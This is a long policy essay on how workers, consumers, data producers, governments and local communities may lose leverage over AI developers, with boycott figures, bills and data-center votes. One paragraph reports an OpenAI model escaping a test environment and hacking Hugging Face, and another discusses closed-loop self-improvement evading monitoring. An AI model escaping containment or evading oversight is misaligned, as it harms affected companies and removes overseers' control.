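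Physical workers will probably lose most of their leverage between 2032 and 2045 (the author's estimate). Until then, some may gain power over their own employers as AI takes over the office work around them and physical work becomes the bottleneck. They would gain less leverage over AI developers, because many of their employers still buy little AI. That leverage would grow if developers began to sell the models that control robots, since a strike could then idle the robots too.

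Some manual workers could lose leverage before robots can do their jobs. If AI displaced millions of office workers, many would look for jobs in warehouses, kitchens and care homes, and employers could use them to replace strikers in work that takes little training. Electricians and nurses would have more protection because training their replacements takes years.

The earliest sign of a faster decline in leverage would be a large warehouse or factory using robots to keep shipping through a strike. A sharp fall in robot prices would matter more than an impressive demonstration, because a company needs enough machines to replace a whole shift. If robots still needed frequent human help in the early 2030s, the estimated range of dates should move later, and the people helping them would be in a strong position to strike.

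## What it costs a developer when consumers or data producers withdraw

Consumers can pressure an AI developer without going through an employer. They can move to a rival, give up AI altogether, or withhold the data that models learn from. Moving to a rival harms the industry least. If a customer cancels a $20 ChatGPT subscription and buys Claude instead, OpenAI loses $20 a month and Anthropic gains about as much. Switching can therefore win only terms that some developer is willing to offer. People who want strict limits on military use may find a company that has them, but switching won't help people who want every developer to stop building more capable models.

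A consumer boycott of AI would reduce revenue across the industry, but the average boycotter would give up more value than developers would lose in revenue from that person. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) used online choice experiments to estimate how much money Americans would want in return for going without generative AI. The estimated benefit to consumers was well above the industry's estimated US revenue. A complete boycott may also not be possible. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out that AI already runs inside search engines, email, banking and phones.

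People seem more loyal to AI than to any one brand. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, describes a working paper that uses card payments by 174 million US consumers. In April 2026, 2.9% of them paid for a major AI service, and the four largest providers each kept only 20% to 45% of their subscribers for a year. Consumers increasingly treated the chatbots as close substitutes, which makes it easy to join a boycott of one company. But the high turnover makes a boycott harder for the company to notice, because even a provider that keeps 45% of its subscribers for a year loses about 6% of them in a typical month.

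### The boycott of ChatGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign that asks people to cancel ChatGPT, began in January 2026 and grew quickly at the end of February. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its technology. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks broke down. QuitGPT accused OpenAI of putting profit before public safety.

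In early March the campaign to boycott ChatGPT claimed more than 2.5 million participants. According to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, that number included people who had canceled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app, or only shared news of the boycott. If all of them had quit, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users.

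Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports data from the app-data firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday, February 28, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as the day before, and downloads fell by 13%. But daily American users were down only about 2% from a week earlier. Many who deleted the app were probably not regular users.

The effect on revenue was almost certainly small. Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, assumes that 10 million people leave, four times the number the campaign claimed, and that 5% of them had been paying $20 a month each. OpenAI would then lose $10 million a month. Over a year, that is 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion it aimed to earn in 2026.

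The boycott explains only part of Claude's growth in customers. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that the number of consumers paying for Claude rose by about 75% between January and mid-May. Emarketer's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* dates the steepest rise from late January through February, so it started before OpenAI signed its deal. ChatGPT's share of the US chatbot app market had already fallen from 69% to 45% in the year to January. Many people also add an app without dropping the old one. About one in five chatbot users now has more than one, Alberto writes, up from one in twenty at the end of 2023. ChatGPT kept growing and passed one billion monthly users in May. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that the campaign was still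 urging people to delete the app in June.

OpenAI changed its contract with the Pentagon on March 2, two days after announcing the deal. The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The company added that the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the new terms also cover personal data that the government buys commercially, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

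It is unclear how much the new wording matters. The word "intentionally" is open to interpretation, and the San Antonio Observer reported that critics couldn't check OpenAI's account because the full contract was not public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited a report that the revised agreement was still unsigned on March 3. Many of the people who left had been angry about the contract itself, which OpenAI kept.

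The timing suggests that public pressure mattered, but it doesn't separate the boycott's effect from that of other pressure. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the change followed widespread criticism of the contract's vague wording, and employees of OpenAI and Google were protesting at the same time. The new clauses most directly address the criticism of the wording. The boycott probably made OpenAI act faster, but there is little evidence that it shaped the terms.

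### How big a boycott needs to be

Rutger Bregman, a historian who promoted QuitGPT, argued that the boycotts of Nestlé from 1977 and Bud Light in 2023 worked because they had a clear target and people had good alternatives. Resist and Unsubscribe, a wider campaign against technology companies, repeats the same advice from QuitGPT's organizers that boycotts should be "narrow and easy", as the ChatGPT boycott was. But two successes are weak evidence for this rule, because narrow and easy boycotts may also fail often. Nestlé's critics needed seven years, until 1984, to get the company to accept an international code on marketing baby formula, and a boycott of an AI developer may not have that long.

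Alberto cites an experiment, published in 2018, in which Damon Centola and colleagues had 10 groups of 20 people settle on a shared convention, then planted people who pushed for a different one. When the planted people made up less than 25% of a group, the convention survived. At 25% the whole group changed, even when the researchers doubled or tripled the reward for keeping the old convention. In one trial, four planted people converted nobody and five converted everyone. A quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 225 million people.

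The threshold for a boycott is probably much lower than that. The participants were playing a coordination game, in which people gain by doing what others do, whereas a chatbot works just as well if your friends use another one. Alberto also thinks the threshold for leaving a product may be lower.

A boycott has to cost the company more than the concession would, which doesn't require every customer to join. OpenAI's 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million for one year. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so about 830,000 people would have to cancel for a year to match the contract's maximum value. That is 2.4% of the 35 million individual subscribers in Alberto's figures. A boycott can therefore cost a company more than one disputed deal is worth, even if the loss is a tiny share of its total revenue.

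This comparison leaves out the goodwill of the US government, which OpenAI may value far more than $200 million. It also shows that the number of subscribers soon limits consumers' leverage. If a safety rule would delay a new model and cost OpenAI $10 billion, almost 42 million subscribers would have to cancel for a year to match that loss, which is more subscribers than OpenAI had.

### Who pays the developers

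PitchBook (2026) put the enterprise share of Anthropic's revenue at 80% in June, which leaves about 20% for individual subscribers and everyone else. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports from the company's stock market filing that revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The number of businesses paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900.

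OpenAI relies more on individuals. At $20 a month each, its 35 million individual subscribers would pay $8.4 billion a year, or 28% of its $30 billion revenue target. This estimate is rough because some subscribers pay less than $20, others pay far more, and OpenAI also earns money from advertising to free users. Alberto reports that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27%, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%.

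Governments buy comparatively little. The Pentagon contract was worth at most 0.7% of OpenAI's target. At the end of February, President Trump said he would direct federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but the company's revenue still rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17 billion in the third, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

The cost of a consumer boycott depends on this mix:

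share of revenue lost = consumers' share of revenue × share of consumers who leave

The table shows a hypothetical developer that starts with $30 billion in revenue, 60% of it from consumers. Each year, consumer revenue grows by 20% and business revenue doubles.

| Year | Consumer sales | Business sales | Consumers' share | Loss if one in ten leaves | Loss as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
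| 0 | $18.0 billion | $12 billion | 60% | $1.8 billion | 6.0% |
| 1 | $21.6 billion | $24 billion | 47% | $2.2 billion | 4.7% |
| 2 | $25.9 billion | $48 billion | 35% | $2.6 billion | 3.5% |
| 3 | $31.1 billion | $96 billion | 24% | $3.1 billion | 2.4% |

Each year the boycott costs the developer more money, but the developer depends less on the people who can join it. Consumers lose leverage here even though they are spending more than ever and no AI system has replaced them. If eight in ten of those who leave buy the same service from a rival, the industry loses only a fifth of these amounts.

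A small loss of revenue can hurt a company with high fixed costs. Anthropic's adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026 was $1.62 billion. If consumers brought in 20% of its revenue and one in ten left, it would lose about $330 million over six months, or a fifth of that income, unless it could cut its costs. That would be difficult because Anthropic can't cancel 70% of its $630 billion in computing contracts, according to Tully. But while computing power is scarce, Anthropic could use the capacity freed by departing consumers to serve businesses.

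Consumers' power to put pressure on OpenAI by switching to a competitor will probably decline between 2027 and 2032, as business sales outgrow subscriptions (the author's estimate). Anthropic's individual subscribers already have little such power. Consumers' power to put pressure on developers by giving up AI altogether was weak from the start and will probably decline sooner, between 2027 and 2030, as more banks, employers and phone makers build AI into services that people can't easily avoid (the author's estimate).

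Individuals' share of OpenAI's revenue is the figure to watch. If it fell below 20% before 2028, the early end of the range for switching would look right. Higher subscriber retention would also support the early end, because it would mean people found it harder to leave. Strong growth in advertising would push both ranges later, because people who have never paid for a chatbot could then reduce a developer's revenue by leaving.

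### What withheld data can do

A data strike could in principle hurt every developer at once, because they all train their models on much of the same text. But text is easy to copy, and *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* argues that competition therefore drives the price of information towards zero, and that people hand over their data for free services in billions of small exchanges. A single journalist who withholds her articles from training achieves nothing if a hundred others cover the same events.

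The paper proposes that journalists, researchers and artists pool their work in organizations that bargain for them. Such an organization would hold its members' data, block developers from collecting it without permission, and license it on terms that could include limits on how the resulting AI is used, as well as payment. But competition law may treat such a pool as a cartel, and neither side can reliably tell how much any set of data improves a model.

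Existing agreements don't go nearly as far. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) cites the 2023 Hollywood writers' contract, which bars studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The contract doesn't bind the companies that train the models.

Lawsuits impose direct costs on developers. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That was more than its revenue in the first half of that year, but by the second quarter of 2026 the company was taking in $1.5 billion every 12 days. The judge had ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought was lawful, so the authors won money for the piracy but no right to refuse to have their books used for training.

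Developers also keep the data they collected before a strike. Vincent, Thebault-Spieker and Desprez describe something close to an accidental strike. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, programmers began asking it questions they would once have posted on Stack Overflow, a public forum, and weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months. They estimate that such a site needs about 10,000 visits to produce one especially good document. If visits halved and visitors contributed half as often, the site would produce only a quarter as many such documents. They feared that models in 2030 could be weaker than those of 2024 as a result.

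Coding is now among the things AI does best, so that fear looks misplaced in the field where the forum's decline should have hurt most. One reason is that developers have found substitutes for new human writing. They train models on synthetic data, which is text that another model produces, and on simulated tasks. In one such task, a model writes a program, software runs it to check whether it works, and the model learns from the result without a person writing out the right answer. Vincent and colleagues accepted that such methods might help and that companies could pay people for data directly. Paid experts could still strike, but a developer that hires them one at a time can usually find others.

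These substitutes work less well where software can't check the answer. Simulated patients can teach a model something about medicine, but a hospital would want to test the model on real cases before relying on it. Vincent (2025), in *On AI-driven Job Apocalypses and Collective Bargaining for Information*, suggests that a shortage of test data could limit where companies can deploy AI. Test data may therefore keep its value longer than training data. But hospitals and laboratories hold most of it, so patients would gain leverage only if those institutions bargained on their behalf.

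People who write ordinary public text have probably lost most of their leverage already and will probably lose most of the rest by 2029. For holders of specialist records that software can't easily simulate, the decline will probably come between 2029 and 2037. Both are the author's estimates, and they should move later if higher courts decide that developers need permission to train on published work, or if a large pool of producers wins a license that restricts how developers use its data. They should move earlier if models trained mainly on synthetic data and simulated tasks begin to match the leading models in medicine or law. The share of revenue that developers spend on licenses and expert-made data would be the best ongoing measure of how much they still need from people.

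## Whether governments can still refuse AI developers

A government can take an AI developer's best model off the market in an afternoon, as the US government did to Anthropic in June 2026, whereas boycotts and data strikes rarely cost a developer more than a few percent of its revenue. But this government power gives the public leverage only if voters can make the government use it, and voters can lose influence over a government even as it gains power over developers.

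Suppose a developer would lose 30% of its expected gains if a government withheld permission, and there is a 50% chance that the government would withhold it when voters wanted it to. The public's leverage is 0.30 × 0.50, or 0.15. The government later gains the legal power to halt all of the developer's new models, which doubles the potential loss to 60%. Over the same years, the government comes to rely on those models for its army and its tax revenue, and the chance that it would follow voters' wishes falls to 20%. The public's leverage is now 0.60 × 0.20, or 0.12. In this invented case, the public loses leverage even though the government has gained power over the developer.

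### What Americans think and how they vote

AP-NORC reported in October 2026 that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in all of them (*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

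Questions about regulation produce even larger majorities. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites Quinnipiac's finding that 91% of Americans think the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, while 74% don't trust the leaders of AI companies. But "guardrails" could mean anything from a voluntary audit to a ban on new models, so people in that 91% could want very different rules. The AI Policy Institute asked about a more specific rule, and 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed way to shut AI systems down, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu, which was promoting a bill on the subject.

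Few people vote on these opinions. About 91% of voters want guardrails, but only 1% chose a candidate in the midterms because of AI, which ranked last among the issues that drove votes. Those voters can decide a close race only if the candidates differ on AI, and the industry's Leading the Future network backed both parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a forecast that AI money in the 2028 election will far exceed what was spent in the midterms.

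### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest test of the government's power over developers came on June 12, three days after Anthropic released two new models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms the news reports of a forced withdrawal, but specifies that the government ordered the company to suspend access only for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It left its older models running.

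The statement gives only Anthropic's side of the dispute. It says that the letter contained no details and that officials had described a way around Fable's safeguards only verbally. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique turned up a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt essentially all new releases. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) says the decision followed a review of national security concerns, and *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained those concerns.

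A company with hundreds of millions of users obeyed an order within hours, even though it thought the order was mistaken. Congress had passed no law on dangerous AI models. The administration instead used its power over exports. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this use of export power an escalation in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Voters had no visible part in any of this. The administration made its decision in private and reversed it 18 days later, also in private. It could also use such power against what many voters want. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company defended the kind of limits on military use that people boycotting ChatGPT also wanted.

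### What governments can block

Export controls aside, the federal government mostly relies on agreements that developers are free to leave. President Trump's executive order of June 2 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) lets the government spend up to a month before release vetting the most advanced models for national security risks, but developers take part voluntarily (Newsday, 2026). In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), though a company that chooses its own auditor can also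 replace it.

Three proposals in Congress would turn these arrangements into law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they differ in who tests the models and what happens by default.

| Proposal | Who tests models | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organizations | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
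| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organizations | Any advanced model, until the regulator approves its release |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models that fail federal standards or seem unacceptably dangerous, and capability growth beyond set limits |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, because it would cover models that companies use only internally and could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm others. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

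Its weakness is that most measures would start 18 months after passage, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. If models' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double five times while the regulator prepares, a 32-fold increase. Members of Congress will also have to reintroduce the proposals, since unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress convenes in January. Democrats will control that Congress, but they can't override a presidential veto without substantial Republican support.

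State laws already bind developers, but they mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces this emphasis partly to the controversy over an earlier California bill, SB 1047, after which several states moved away from liability. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

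Federal lawmakers have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 a Senate committee tied a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to broadband funding (Transformer, *The moratorium fight continues*), but the full Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In June 2026 a draft called the Great American AI Act proposed a three-year moratorium. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal framework yet but judged that it did more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. In July the first version of the FRONTIER Act replaced that proposal with a narrower override. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the new override would take effect immediately and never expire, while the system of private auditors meant to replace state oversight would take years to build. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington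 block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft in September again combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws.

None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws. This is some of the best evidence that voters gained influence over Congress during 2026, because sponsors dropped a concession to developers that almost every earlier draft had included. However, this evidence comes only from drafts, which developers have not yet had to obey.

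European law goes further on paper. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. As adopted in 2024, it let the European Commission enforce these duties from August 2026, when it could fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue and demand that they withdraw a model. If a company earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue every quarter for a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. But a developer that withdrew a model only from Europe would keep its American customers, so the Commission can't stop a model from being built.

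### How permission could become hard to withhold

A government may keep all these powers but become unwilling to use them. The most familiar worry is that if growth, pensions and tax revenue depend on AI, stopping it could cause a recession. The Bank of England's figures on AI debt suggest how far the damage might spread. But stopping one developer costs much less than stopping them all. Suppose five developers have equal sales and 80% of a blocked developer's customers can switch to a rival. Blocking one reduces the industry's sales by only 4%, whereas blocking all five eliminates them. Governments will therefore be able to refuse a single developer long after they find it too expensive to refuse the industry. They could then still punish a company for breaking a rule, but could not slow AI development everywhere.

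The same reasoning applies to the armed forces. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that eight AI companies agreed in May to deploy their systems on the military's classified networks. A commander who plans operations with one company's model has a reason to oppose restrictions on it. With eight suppliers, the Pentagon can drop one, as it did with Anthropic, though that would be harder if the others were much worse. Congress could also limit what the military does with AI. A bill described in *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026) would require a clear chain of command for lethal strikes and restrict domestic mass surveillance.

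Rivalry with China has already delayed one policy. On May 21, Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the June executive order, saying he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). But he signed a similar order 12 days later. Bullock attributes a wider change in the administration's attitude to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, which made the danger of AI hacking hard to dismiss. Before that, officials had mostly played down such risks and tried to override state safety laws. Rivalry may therefore be a reason for control as well as against it, because a model that can break into American networks is a security problem whoever built it.

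Developers also help to write the rules. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis of the June order, gives an example. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners could use it. Some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and that it would override some state laws. Anthropic had called in June for a fair and transparent legal process for blocking unsafe models, and the bill offered one with a very high threshold. After safety advocates objected, the company said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised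 to rewrite it. Public scrutiny helped in this case, but it depended on someone leaking the bill.

Even a regulator willing to refuse a developer needs people who can tell whether a model is dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal office that evaluates advanced models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that a requirement to pass an assessment before release "binds in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". It adds that because there are only about five leading developers, the government could do the testing itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors.

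Officials' ignorance helps developers more when the government must prove a model dangerous to block it than when developers need approval to release it. Suppose developers finish ten models in a year and the regulator has time to assess six. Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, the other four stay off the market. Under a law like Anthropic's leaked draft, they go on sale because nobody has shown a court that they are dangerous. Licensing therefore gives developers a reason to lobby for a bigger regulator, while a law like the draft gives them a reason to keep it small. But a licensing regulator under pressure from waiting companies may approve models it hasn't understood.

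Finally, governments can't recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Anthropic could switch off Fable because it ran on servers that the company controlled, but a developer can't get back copies of published weights. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), from 80,000 Hours, describes an interview in which Leicht, a policy researcher, estimates that openly available models are about four months behind the leading ones and expects that gap to grow. If he is right, governments will keep control of the newest models and lose it over older ones. They may also know little about models that companies never release. Leicht thinks governments could hardly monitor AI systems that improve their successors in a closed loop, and he would ban such loops specifically.

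### What incidents can change

AI failures have been the strongest force in the other direction. In July, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. A month later, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act wanted to add containment rules because of the same incident, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). By October, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee also supported a kill switch, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

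Some pressure came from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents a bill on monitoring AI self-improvement as a response to that statement. A developer might sign such a statement because it wants its rivals to slow down too, so it may accept restrictions that it would resist if they applied to it alone.

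AI incidents are unusual in that they both raise public support for control and alarm officials who ignore polls. But their effect may fade. By December the summer's incidents had led to several bills but no federal statute, and an incident large enough to get one passed might be a disaster.

### Countries without a frontier developer

People outside the United States and China can vote for their own governments, but those governments have no leading developer at home to regulate. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht counts 193 such countries. He thinks Americans who fear falling into a permanent underclass are among the best protected, because they elect the government that can tax the leading companies or shut them down. Other countries will feel the disruption but have no say in it.

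The events of 2026 support his concern about access. No foreign firm or government was on Anthropic's first list of organizations that could use Mythos, and the US government intervened when the company wanted to extend access. By late May a few American firms had a two-month head start. The export order in June named foreigners. Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If companies adopt these controls, a future order could cut off foreigners without affecting American customers, who would then have less reason to complain to Congress.

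Leicht prefers to trade something the developers need. A country with available land and power could build data centers quickly, rent the computing capacity to American companies, and demand access to every model sold in the United States. He would sign with companies rather than the US government, because a developer that depends on a foreign data center will lobby against an order that endangers it. Countries could also protect their position in the few parts of the supply chain where they are hard to replace. Dutch machines make the most advanced chips, and South Korea produces much of the fast memory those chips need. Withholding both would hurt every developer at once, but the United States could answer a joint threat with tariffs or stop sharing intelligence, and each supplier would be tempted to make its own deal.

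Leicht has also estimated that a group of allied democracies could build its own leading model for about $500 billion over four years, with each six months of delay adding about $100 billion. The project would need some 3 million advanced chips, probably American, and he doubts that it will happen.

He warns against a cheaper form of independence, in which countries favor weaker local AI and shield their firms from competition. Their economies might grow steadily while their share of the world economy shrank, until they had little that the leading countries wanted. This argument depends on the newest models keeping a large advantage. If year-old models are good enough for most purposes, favoring local AI will do much less economic harm.

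Most of these bargains would also give the public access to models without any control over developers. If Germany secures equal access to the next American model, a German voter can use it on the same day as a Texan but has no more influence over how the developer tested it. To gain that influence, European governments would have to put safety terms in the same contracts, or be willing to enforce the AI Act even when a developer threatens to stay out of the European market.

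### When governments' refusals may stop serving the public

In the United States, the public's leverage through government is probably still growing. It will probably begin to decline between 2029 and 2040 (the author's estimate). The decline could start well before elections or courts fail, because a government can answer to voters on schools and hospitals and still find AI too important to restrict. It would start around 2029 if the Congress elected in 2026 passes nothing that binds developers and the president who takes office in January 2029 inherits an economy and a military that depend on AI every day. It would start around 2040 if several developers keep competing until then, so that blocking one would do little harm.

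Countries without a frontier developer will probably begin to lose their leverage between 2027 and 2033 (the author's estimate). Those that control chip supplies or large data centers should keep it longest.

The American range should move later if Congress requires approval before release and the regulator then rejects a model from a leading company, publishes its reasons and wins in court. Passing the law alone would matter less. The range should move earlier if Congress overrides state laws in exchange for voluntary audits, or if a court rules that only proof of imminent catastrophe can justify blocking a model. Another failure to legislate in 2027 would be stronger evidence for an earlier range than the failures so far, since Democrats will run Congress and can no longer blame Republican committee chairs. The clearest sign that the decline had begun would be a serious incident after which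 the government declined to restrict the model because of the possible effect on share prices or military operations.

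## Whether building data centers strengthens or weakens the public's position

AI developers need data centers, and each data center needs local approval. Cloud companies and specialist firms build most of them and rent the computing power to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A county that rejects a data center therefore hurts the company building it first and affects the developer later, when computing power becomes scarcer or more expensive.

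Some people expect places that host data centers to gain power over the industry as it invests more there. Others think the public's power comes from being able to refuse permits, so the public gives up some of that power each time it grants one. American voters and local officials refused many permits in 2026, which provides some evidence of how refusals affect the industry.

### What a site needs

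| What a data center needs | Who can refuse it | What they can change once it is running |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | City or county, sometimes its voters directly | Little, except for extensions |
| Grid connection and power | Utility, grid operator, state utility commission | Power rates, and who loses power in a shortage |
| Water | City utility or water district | Prices and drought limits |
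| Tax terms | City, county and state | Rates and exemptions, unless a contract fixes them |
| Air permit for generators | State environmental agency | Conditions at renewal |

A builder can do without a tax break but usually needs most of the rest, so a single refusal can stop a project. In Janesville, Wisconsin, the city also owns the land. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, describes a proposal for an 800-megawatt, $8 billion campus there, on the site of a General Motors plant that closed in 2008. In November 2026, the city's voters gave themselves a veto over any project on the site costing more than $450 million.

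### What voters decided in 2026

By Ballotpedia's count, voters decided 47 local measures on data centers in 2026, and 46 went against the industry. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) breaks down the 41 on the November 3 ballot. Voters approved five full bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums and seven milder measures, and they defeated 13 proposals that favored data centers. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. The total somewhat overstates the public's power, because nine of the industry's 40 defeats were nonbinding votes and 11 of the 17 bans were in Ohio.

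Elections for state office could matter more. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot — and They Lost Everywhere*, reports that Democrats won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission for the first time since 1996. The commission sets the terms on which the state's main utility supplies data centers. Republicans had already lost two of its five seats in 2025 because voters were angry about electricity bills.

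*Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) lists new governors in Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas who promised to stop or pause data center construction statewide. The winners in New York and Oregon pledged to extend existing pauses. New York had begun a one-year moratorium in July, and *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported industry fears that other states would copy it. Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed a moratorium, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Her elected successor has called for one.

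Cities continued to restrict data centers after the midterm elections. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports that Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium on the largest data centers a week after the vote, although nobody had applied to build one. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 2027. The Memphis council was more divided, splitting 6-6 on an 18-month pause and passing a 135-day pause in October by seven votes to five.

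### How much capacity the refusals touch

Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, counts 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, 41% of the national total, in nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. Texas accounts for 88.4 of those gigawatts, and its outgoing Republican governor had already paused new grid approvals and state permits in August. The other eight states account for about 18% of the national total.

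Thomas expects pauses and new rules rather than permanent bans. Most of the candidates said a moratorium would last until their state had written new rules. Republicans still control the Texas Senate and both chambers in Ohio. The 56.7 gigawatts of data center capacity already under construction across the country are less exposed to these measures.

Local moratoriums had delayed very little data center construction before the election. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes an audit by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. About 21 gigawatts of projects lay in areas with moratoriums, but most moratoriums didn't cover the relevant site, permit or dates. The firm expected delays to only 2.3 gigawatts, compared with the 38 gigawatts the industry expected to bring online in 2027. The audit excluded the Texas pause, which is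 much larger than all the local ones.

Counts of canceled projects look worse for the industry, though they vary widely. Relae, a climate consultancy, found that community opposition stopped 16 projects worth $64 billion in the third quarter of 2026. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that local governments formally denied seven of them and used zoning bans to stop four, while builders withdrew the other five. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports seven cancellations in the same quarter of 2025. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts canceled investment in the third quarter of 2026 at $130 billion, twice Relae's figure. Heatmap News considers even this an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost. About half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled.

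By October, opponents had canceled $260 billion of data center projects, a modest share of what is planned. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* values the American projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030 at about $3 trillion, so the cancellations amount to roughly 9%.

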